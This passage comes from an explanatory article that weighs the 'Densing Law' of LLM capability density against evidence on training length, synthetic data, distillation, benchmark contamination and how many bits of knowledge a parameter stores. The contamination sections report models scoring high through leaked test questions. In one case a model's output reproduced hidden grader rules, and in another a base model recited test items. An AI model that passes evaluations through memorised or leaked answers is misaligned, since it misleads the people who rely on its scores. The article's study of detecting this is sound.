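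The preprint is not entirely consistent with that theory. It suggests that developers raise density by increasing α, the exponent that controls how quickly the loss falls with size. If α rose by 10 percent and nothing else changed, a model with N parameters would match a reference model with N^1.1 parameters. Its density would be N^0.1, which is about 8 for a model of one billion parameters and 12.6 for one of 100 billion. Density would then depend on size even within one family. It would be the same at every size only if developers lowered the constant a and left α unchanged.

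The reference curve for a programming test also depends on how much code the reference models were trained on. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web pages, larger models did better on ordinary questions, but the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. Two of Xiao's five tests are programming tests, so a model's density may partly reflect whether its developer used more code than the MiniCPM team did.

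### A line through the record-holders

The Densing Law describes only the highest density at each date. Most models fall below the line, and some, like Llama-3.1-405B, fall far below it. Records can only rise or stay level, so a line through them will nearly always slope upwards and appear to fit well. In the preprint, the line explains 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the record (R² of 0.912). That would be impressive for 29 independent measurements, but it is much less so for a series of records.

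Record densities also rise as more models are released. If developers made no progress and densities varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the best of 50 models would still be about twice as dense, on average, as the best of five. This effect is far too small to produce a 30-fold rise. Errors in the scores add to it, because a model is more likely to set the record if its score is too high, whether through luck or because its developer had seen the test questions. If such errors grew over time, they would make the line steeper.

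Sturgeon and Chan accuse Xiao's group of "several statistical tricks" that make the result look more significant than it is. The accusation is in a footnote that doesn't list the tricks, so it is hard to judge. Fitting the line to records may be one of them. They acknowledge that open models of a given size have become much better at tests of skill since 2023, often dramatically.

The group also has a stake in the result. It builds the MiniCPM models, which are small enough to run on phones and other devices, and some of its members work at the company ModelBest. The preprint recommends that developers aim for density instead of raw performance, as MiniCPM does. One of the group's models is among the densest in the preprint, and the group used its own text and models for both steps of the reference curve. Google's Gemma-2-9B reached a similar density, so the record doesn't depend on MiniCPM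 alone. A repeat of the analysis by another team, with other reference models, would be better evidence of whether the result holds than either of these points.

### More training for each parameter

Sturgeon and Chan also ask why the law counts parameters instead of computation, and whether the law could result from developers putting ever more computation into small models. Meta's models allow a rough answer. The first two columns below show models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the third shows the largest model of the older family.

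| | LLaMA 7B | Llama 3 8B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | February 2023 | July 2024 (version 3.1) | February 2023 |
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 8 billion | 65.2 billion |
| Training text | 1.0 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Training operations | 4.0 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Operations per parameter | 6 × 10¹² | 90 × 10¹² | 8.4 × 10¹² |
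| MMLU | 35.1 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| HumanEval | 10.5 | 72.6 | 23.7 |
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 84.5 | 50.9 |

The training operations are 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 3 8B received 15 times as much training per parameter as LLaMA 7B.

Measured against the older LLaMA family, Llama 3 8B has a density of about 17. If the LLaMA curve continued past 65 billion parameters at the rate of its last step, from 33 to 65 billion, a LLaMA model would need about 140 billion parameters to match Llama 3 8B's MMLU score of 69.4. But Llama 3 8B also used 1.3 times as many training operations as LLaMA 65B and scored only six points higher, so the two models are much closer per training operation. Even the six points overstate the gap, because Meta had fine-tuned the version of Llama 3 in the table, while LLaMA 65B is a base model. When Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on instructions, its score rose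 to 68.9, within a point of Llama 3 8B's. On exam questions, Meta seems to have got most of the new model's density by training a smaller model on more text.

The result is different for programming and school mathematics. Llama 3 8B solves three times as many HumanEval problems as LLaMA 65B and scores 84.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 50.9 percent. An extra 30 percent of training can't account for that. Meta changed the network's design very little and credits the gains mainly to better and more varied text and to the larger scale of training. About 17 percent of the tokens in Llama 3's training text were code and 25 percent were mathematics and reasoning. Text from the code-hosting site GitHub made up 4.5 percent of the first LLaMA's training data. Fine-tuning probably helped as well, but Xiao and colleagues assess only base models, so their figures would not include its effect.

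The group's own scaling law shows how much density could rise from longer training, with no improvement in the quality of the text or the design of the model. Suppose the two terms of the loss are equal for a model trained on a trillion tokens, and the exponents α and β are equal too. Training the model on 15 times as much text would then lower its loss exactly as much as making it 15 times larger, so its density would rise 15-fold. In practice the exponents differ, and the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla in 2022 give about a ninefold rise for a model of 7 billion parameters.

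Fixing D₀ at a trillion tokens hides this effect. If the formula used each model's actual amount of training text instead, a model would get credit only for outperforming a reference model trained on the same amount. That density would better measure progress in methods, but many developers don't disclose how much text they use, and for models trained on 15 trillion tokens the curve would extend even further beyond the reference models.

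The original version may still be more useful to someone who only runs models, because the developer trains a model once but users need computation for every answer. Touvron and colleagues gave this reason for training their models on more text than Hoffmann's formula recommended. Training a small model for longer takes more computation, but the model then takes less to run. Their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, although the formula recommended only 200 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model. The density that matters to users therefore rises when developers train small models for longer, even without a better training method.

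Xiao and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text, citing the growth from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They don't try to separate the two causes. They report that shrinking a finished model usually fails to raise its density, so developers seem to have gained density mainly through training. They expect density to keep rising for a considerable time.

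The most serious weakness that *Densing Law of LLMs* concedes is in the test scores. It leaves out models with post-training partly because the data used at that stage may resemble the test questions, but it acknowledges that many developers now also mix such data into the earlier training of base models, and that some models are over-optimised for well-known tests. It leaves the problem to future work, with a plan to use newly written tests. On a curve that rises 15 points per tenfold increase in size, a model that gained five points this way would appear more than twice as dense as it is.

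## Separating better training data from training on the test

A small model can reach a high capability density because its developer trained it on text with more to learn per token. Such a model should also do well on tasks that nobody has tested yet. But if the training text contained the test questions, or close copies of them, the score predicts little about how well the model does other tasks.

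### The same model on different text

The best evidence that data matters comes from experiments in which researchers fix the model and the number of training tokens and change only the text. Microsoft drew attention to the importance of data in 2023 with phi-1, a small code-writing model trained on filtered web data and textbook-style material written by a larger model. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) recounts that the Phi models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, outperformed models up to ten times their size. That comparison was not controlled, since the larger models came from other developers. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project set up a fairer comparison by giving all participants the same pool of web pages and the same training recipes, so that they competed only on which pages to use.

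*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used DataComp-LM's selection as its baseline. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, repeatedly trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tests. The web pages came from FineWeb, a public collection, and a classifier had rated them for educational value.

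| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with the lowest ratings | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages with the highest ratings | 11.82 |
| DataComp-LM's selection | 13.77 |
| Half highest-rated pages, half pages rewritten as tables | 17.18 |

The scores are low because the model is small and its training was short. For the last row, SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, turned each page into a table followed by a question and an answer. The fixed training budget doesn't include this rewriting, which takes at least 8 days on one graphics processor per experiment.

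Mixtures with 60 to 80 percent rewritten text did best. When the team trained only on rewritten pages, scores fell, mainly on tests of everyday common sense. The best share probably depends on the amount of computation. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) estimates that it rises with computation on every test it covers, although some of those estimates extrapolate beyond the amounts it tried.

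Niklaus's team then trained models of four sizes, again on 21 billion tokens each:

| Parameters | Highest-rated web pages | Half of them replaced by rewritten tables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.59 | 14.30 |
| 1.7 billion | 12.09 | 17.25 |
| 2.9 billion | 12.67 | 17.89 |
| 6.2 billion | 13.38 | 18.61 |

The smallest model trained with rewritten text beat the largest model trained without it, although the largest has 12 times as many parameters. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the data, because the largest model had too little text to make full use of its size. It received only 3.4 tokens per parameter, and the usual rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. The gain from rewriting was nearly the same at every size, between 4.7 and 5.2 points, so the largest model kept its lead when both were trained with rewritten text.

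DatologyAI, which sells data curation, got a similar result with more training. It trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 14 tests. RedPajama is a barely filtered collection of web text, and the datasets in the other three rows include text that language models wrote or rewrote.

| Training text | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
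|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-Synth | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb (DatologyAI's own) | 60.8 | 63.7 |

These scores let us express the gain from better data as an increase in model size. With RedPajama, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters adds 3.1 points. Training the 3-billion model on BeyondWeb instead adds 7.3 points, which makes it equivalent to a RedPajama model with roughly 30 billion parameters. Compared with models trained on Nemotron-Synth, the same model is equivalent to one with only about 7 billion. Its density is therefore 10 or 2.3, depending on which data the reference models were trained on. The lower figure is more reliable because 30 billion parameters is far beyond the largest model DatologyAI trained.

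A developer can also use the gain to shorten training. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match the performance it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama.

DatologyAI has an interest in these results and has not released the data, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly. It also started from a selection of DataComp-LM's pages, so part of the gain over RedPajama may come from choosing better pages rather than rewriting them. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of the prompts in DatologyAI's paper, which ask a model to summarise a page or to continue it, and neither beat the DataComp-LM baseline. That is weak evidence against BeyondWeb, because DatologyAI had used both prompts as simple baselines and found them much worse than its own method.

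### Text that looks like the test

Some of the gain from rewriting may come from the format. Averaged over four kinds of rewriting by SmolLM2, roughly half of the improvement over DataComp-LM came from one test, SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a short passage. Scores on it rose from 42.6 to 59.7. Much of the rewritten text consists of information followed by questions and answers, a format close to SQuAD's. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene will probably continue, scores fell from 9.3 to 7.8. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data in general with data whose format matches the benchmarks. The improvement is real for someone who needs a model to answer questions about documents, but the average may overstate the gain in general ability.

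The team also looked for leaked questions by counting documents that share a run of ten words with any test item. It found 735 such documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text and 841 in the original pages. But this check would miss a leaked question if rewriting left no run of ten words in common with the test item.

### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from text that the teacher wrote, as phi-1 did, or from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With probabilities, training minimises

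loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose a sentence reads "She poured herself a cup of tea". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "tea" and treats "coffee" as no better than "gravel". If the teacher gives 50 percent to "tea" and 40 percent to "coffee", the student learns from the same sentence that both are sensible.

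Xiao and colleagues checked five models that developers had made from larger ones by distillation or by pruning, which means removing the less important parts of a network. Three came from Llama-3.1-8B and two from Gemma-2-27B. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original, although distillation might be expected to raise density. The researchers suspect that developers didn't train the other four for long enough after shrinking them.

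This comparison doesn't show whether distillation helped. A distilled model with one billion parameters could be less dense than its teacher and still much better than the same model trained without a teacher. The one exception, Gemma-2-9B, also matters to the Densing Law because it is one of the two models at the top of the law's trend, and part of its density comes from distilling a model three times as large.

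Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, measured the effect of a teacher directly in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that, given enough text and computation, a student does not end up with a lower error than a model of the same size trained directly. The student reaches a given error with less computation, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with its size. This saving is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, so a developer who needs a single small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly.

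The teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own error. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for the small model to imitate. A developer therefore can't keep improving a small model by training larger teachers.

If these results hold for commercial models, a large teacher lets a small model reach high density with less training, and longer training could replace the teacher. But Apple's experiments only cover predicting ordinary web text. Teacher quality may matter more in the later training stage, when many developers teach a small model to reason from worked solutions written by a stronger model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by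 Claude Opus 4.5, and its scores rose further when a better teacher wrote the reasoning.

Rewriting seems to depend much less on model size. In Niklaus's experiments, a rewriting model with one billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion (15.3 points against 14.8). DatologyAI found little benefit beyond 3 billion parameters. Only 57 percent of the equations in SmolLM2's rewritten text were correct, compared with 79 percent for a Qwen3 model of the same size, but student models learned more from SmolLM2's text. Qwen3's text was repetitive, and 7,619 of its 10,000 samples began with the same ten characters. These results are hard to explain if the student models were mainly copying the rewriter's knowledge.

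The experiments still don't show that anyone can reach a high density without using a large model somewhere in the process. The classifier that rated the FineWeb pages relied on the judgement of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The developers of Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 all used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, according to Niklaus and colleagues, and they rarely publish the runs that would separate the effect of those tokens from other factors. Someone has usually had to train a large model at some point, but this need not be repeated for every small model, because a single teacher or set of ratings can serve many.

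### How test questions reach the training text

Benchmarks are public, and people copy their questions into code repositories, blog posts and collections of practice problems. Developers who collect training data from the web collect these copies too. Developers also build post-training data from public problem sets, and some write practice tasks in the style of a benchmark or include the benchmark's own questions by mistake or on purpose.

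Even careful developers make such mistakes. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo 3 models and filters it to remove test questions. Spiesberger's team still found that one of the post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The institute has since fixed the error.

Questions that match in substance but not in wording are much more common. The team searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and one percent of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which it defines as training examples from which a model could learn to solve a particular test question. It found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, one of the two programming tests behind the Densing Law. Published filtering methods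 look mainly for shared wording, and no single method removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

The MBPP figure calls for some caution. The team used a language model to judge whether two problems match, and it wrongly matched up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs. At a 5.5 percent error rate, checking a hundred candidates per problem would produce at least one false match for nearly every problem. A stronger model rechecked the matches to remove these errors, so the result depends on how strict that second check was. MBPP problems are also elementary. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise that probably appears in any dataset that teaches programming. Nobody would call a textbook contaminated for including it, so at this level there may be no clear line between teaching a skill and leaking the test.

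The effect on scores can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six tests:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 |

The leaked tests added 10.8 points, which would multiply a model's density by about five on a reference curve that rises 15 points per tenfold increase in size. Nobody could tell from an average of 53 whether a developer had cheated or collected more good examples, but the results on individual tests are more informative. On AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, the leaked questions added nothing to a score of 77.5, while the larger clean dataset raised it to 92.5. On Minerva Math, the contaminated model beat the model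 trained on 1.2 million clean examples by seven points, although the contaminated model's average was eight points lower.

### Ways to detect it

A new test that closely imitates the old one is a direct check for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and initially kept them private. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. People also found the new problems no harder to solve.

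Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new test. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on it, whatever their size, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both tests. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Contamination therefore explains only a small part of Phi-2's high capability per parameter on this kind of problem.

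However, a close imitation of a benchmark, such as GSM1k, can make a model seem to have improved at a wider skill when it has improved only at the benchmark's type of question. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Scores rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the half the model had never seen, but barely moved on a related test made of detective stories. The model had improved at MuSR's type of question without measurably improving at the wider skill, an effect they call shallow generalisation. The detective test is a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on it, and the test may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

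Even when the team mixed in reworded questions at about the rate it had found in Olmo's own data, four examples in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 or 11 points. Training on text about similar topics that did not match any question produced no comparable gain.

Another option is to test a model on questions written after its training ended, because it can't have seen them. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's results on medium and hard programming contest problems published after its training data ended. But newer problems may also be harder, and a developer who keeps updating a model can move its training cutoff without announcing it.

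Rewording questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8 percent of a sample of 513 MMLU questions were contaminated. Six models scored 7.0 points lower on average when the questions were reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, the subjects with high contamination rates. Indirect questions may also be harder to understand, so part of the drop could be unrelated to memorization.

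One way to check coding agents for training on the test is to change the tasks slightly. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on 89 coding tasks and then on modified versions of the same tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The models may have memorised solutions, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks, a practice called "benchmaxxing".

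More direct evidence comes from what a model writes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output sometimes included rules that exist only in hidden grading programs. For example, one task requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the grader checks. An automatic judge found such rules in what the model wrote while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

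Qin's team tested base models for leaked questions by letting them keep writing after they answered. Researchers normally show a base model several solved examples and one new question, and stop it after the answer. When allowed to continue, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions of the test in order, with their answers. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The team counted a question as leaked only if the question, its answer options and the reference answer all matched exactly. By this standard, 96 percent of HumanEval and 80 percent of GSM8K had leaked into ERNIE.

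The team then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 tests:

| Base model | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score is too low, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17, which is implausibly low for a model of this quality. The true average for the full set lies somewhere between the two columns, unless the probe missed some leaks, since a model may have trained on a question without reciting it. A model can also reproduce a question exactly without having trained on it. All four models reproduced 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ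 in one word, because seeing one sentence is enough to guess the other.

These results cast doubt on the Densing Law's safeguard of assessing only base models, because ERNIE is a base model and scores 100 on HumanEval, another of the law's five tests. But the team found no leaked MATH-500 questions in any of the four models and hardly any from MMLU-Pro, so the choice of tests can reduce the problem.

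Private tests, like those in Artificial Analysis' index, prevent most training on the test. But outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer. Zhang's team relied on developers not to train on the questions and held back a few problems in case they did.

### Whether small models lose more

In controlled experiments, larger models gain more from the same leak, although other evidence points the other way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included up to several thousand copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and became nearly perfect at around a hundred. The benefit grew with model size. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers,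 scores fell to almost zero at every size.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also finds that contamination has a greater effect on larger models, among models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a 2025 translation experiment that found the same pattern.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and Schaeffer's team used very large doses of test data. A hundred copies of the MATH test come to about 140 million tokens, or 2 percent of the largest model's training text. Extra training on fresh text weakened the leak's effect, and did so more readily in larger models. Developers now train small models on far more text per parameter than Schaeffer's team did, so a leak in their pretraining data may matter less than these experiments suggest. A leak in post-training has less chance to fade, because post-training comes last and uses much less text.

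Zhang's 2024 results suggest that small released models lose more accuracy on new questions than large ones do. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. It seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the answers. This would reconcile the two kinds of evidence, since a large model may memorise more easily but has less to gain from memorising questions it can already solve.

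On questions that are hard even for large models, this advantage should disappear, and the 2026 results fit that explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on the modified coding tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower. Each drop was a little under a fifth of the model's original score, and 89 tasks are too few to tell the two drops apart. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) puts contamination on a tax-law test at about 90 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 30 percent for the older GPT-4.1. Newer frontier models generally had higher rates than earlier ones. The paper draws no conclusion about size, partly because developers often don't publish parameter counts. There is no good reason to assume that only small models have inflated scores, and a small model's density can look too low if the large model in the comparison is the contaminated one.

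### Working out which one explains a high score

Someone who suspects that a small model's score is too good can test it against a larger model with a similar score:

1. Give both models the original test and a modified version with new wording, new numbers or slightly different requirements. The larger model's drop gives an estimate of how much harder the new version is.
2. Subtract that drop from the small model's. Suppose the small model falls from 80 to 70 and the large one from 82 to 79. The small model has lost 7 points more than the change in difficulty explains. On a curve that rises 15 points per tenfold increase in size, this would reduce its density by a factor of 2.9.
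3. Check that the difference is larger than chance. With 1,000 questions in each version, the standard error of those 7 points is about 2.6, so the result is fairly convincing. With 100 questions it is about 8, and the result means very little.
4. Give both models a different test of the same skill, preferably one that is recent or private and has another format. If the small model keeps up on the modified questions but falls behind here, its developer has probably trained it on material in the style of the original benchmark.
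5. If the base model is public, let it keep writing after its answers and look for other test questions. Marking the leaked ones as wrong gives a lower limit for the score on the original test.

If the small model holds its position through all of this, better training is the more likely explanation. That could mean better text or more training per parameter, and only the developer's token counts can distinguish the two. A teacher model may also have contributed. The cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run the model, but a developer who wants to repeat the result will need access to a teacher or a larger training budget.

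The procedure is weakest when the larger model was also trained on the test. Both models' scores then drop by similar amounts, as they would if the new problems were harder. It helps to use several comparison models from different developers and to include one released before the benchmark was public. Zhang's team used GPT-2, which came out before GSM8K, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which was trained only on text older than GSM8K. Each scored about the same on the old and new problems, which is good evidence that the new ones were not harder.

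## Why factual knowledge takes up space that reasoning does not

Even a score free of contamination mixes two abilities, following a procedure and recalling a fact, which seem to depend on model size in different ways. When DeepSeek improved V4 Flash without enlarging it, the model got better at practical work but no better at factual questions. One explanation, from information theory, is that a model has to store any fact that can't be worked out from anything else, and each parameter can store only a limited amount of information.

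A table of the sums of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers would take up nearly 9 million bits, but the rule for carrying digits fits in a few lines, covers every case in the table and works for longer numbers too. No rule gives the year in which a university opened, so a model has to store it. If the year is known only to be between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. A model can save a little by learning that some periods are more likely than others, but better training methods can't remove the remaining bits.

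This puts a lower limit on size:

parameters ≥ number of facts × bits per fact ÷ bits stored per parameter

Storing a million founding years at 9 bits each would take at least 4.5 million parameters if each parameter stored 2 bits. Skills take up space too, but there is no comparable way to calculate the minimum for a skill, and developers keep fitting more skill into models of the same size.

### How much a parameter can store

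Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store by using facts that no model could have seen before. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and wrote these up as short English biographies. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits each one contained. A birth city drawn from 200 equally likely ones contains log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, tested how accurately each model reproduced the facts, and calculated the fewest bits it must have stored to be that accurate.

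Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Converting the finished models to 8 bits per weight didn't reduce the amount of knowledge they stored, but converting them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used just 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

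*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The team measured how many bits a trained model saved when it was used to compress its own training strings. The total rose as they added strings and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. On average, models trained at 16-bit precision stored 3.51 bits per parameter and models trained at 32-bit precision stored 3.83, so doubling the precision raised this by only 9 percent.

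Results vary widely between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-string method on another family of small models and gives 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.0 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and treats this as a lower limit. The figure of 2 from the biographies is probably the best guide to knowledge, because those models had to answer questions about the facts, not just continue a memorised string. All these experiments used models with far fewer than 27 billion parameters.

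If the figures hold for a 27-billion-parameter model, its ceiling would be:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Ceiling for 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 97 billion bits (12.2 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 54 billion bits (6.75 GB) |
| Facts seen 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 27 billion bits (3.4 GB) |
| Random strings, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 21 billion bits (2.6 GB) |

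PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB, or about 31 billion bits, so it can't hold 54 billion bits of facts. If the original model held that many, the compressed one must have lost at least 42 percent of them, and more in practice, since some of its bits must encode skills. PrismML's tests don't show how much it lost. Its knowledge score fell by about ten points, but the exam and science questions behind that score depend more on reasoning and widely known facts than on obscure facts.

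### Testing recall of obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the assistant start-up Pine AI (not Allen-Zhu's co-author of the same surname), built a test for this kind of recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, published in April 2026 and later revised, contains 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. He sorted them with six "landmark" models of increasing capability. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of them could answer.

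| Tier | Landmark model | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
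| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | In what year was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? |

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It was not useful for writing the hard ones, because about 82 percent of its suggestions fell in the first two tiers whatever difficulty Li asked for. He took the hard questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers. Answering a researcher question requires naming the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

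A model's score is the average of its seven tier percentages. In the revised paper, Li fitted a line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(size in billions)

Each doubling of size adds about 4.8 points, so the line gives 47 for a 27-billion-parameter model and 70 for one with 753 billion. The line explains 91 percent of the variation in scores. To test how well scores predict size, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its parameter count from its score. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. GLM-5.2 provides another check, because Li listed it among the models of unknown size and estimated that it had 1.0 trillion parameters, about a third more than it has.

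For mixture-of-experts models, the line works with total parameters. Facts are stored in all the expert blocks, including those that are idle for most tokens. GLM-5.2 scored 72, but the line would predict only 50 from its 40 billion active parameters. Among these models, total parameters explain 67 percent of the variation and active parameters 41 percent. Sturgeon and Chan, who checked the April version of the paper, think these figures overstate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and a narrow range is hard to fit. Their own checks still supported total parameters, and the result is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

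### No clear gain over time

If the Densing Law held for obscure facts, newer models would score higher on them than older models of the same size. Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to both size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points out of 100 a month, while a doubling of density every 3.5 months would imply 1.29. Over the whole period, the gain was about 4 points instead of 42.

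The estimated monthly gain ranges from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so slow improvement remains possible. At the upper end, the density of factual recall would double about every 14 months.

Li made a similar calculation for four standard tests, using scores that developers had published:

| Test | Open models | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
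| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, ten options) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's knowledge probes | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The tests that need the most reasoning improved fastest, and the two that need almost none barely improved. This is good evidence that skill and recall behave differently, although the SimpleQA result rests on only ten models. Part of the gap may come from more exam questions leaking into training data over time.

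Reasoning before answering doesn't make up for missing facts either. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning, which added 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. This suggests that reasoning helps a model recover facts it has stored but can't easily produce.

Sturgeon and Chan repeated the time-trend analysis allowing for differences between developers and between model families, without the reasoning versions, and without the landmark models. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero every time. They accept the result but object to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

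### Why models fall short of the ceiling

Real models seem to store far less knowledge than they could, so the storage limit may not explain the flat trend. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Llama 3 8B is slightly larger, but it answered only 61 percent of the tier 3 questions and 36 percent of the tier 4 questions.

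In the biography experiments, converting models filled to capacity to 4 bits destroyed about two thirds of their storage capacity, but real 27-billion-parameter models lose almost nothing on standard tests at 4 bits. The real models may have had unused capacity, though the compression methods differ and standard tests contain few obscure facts.

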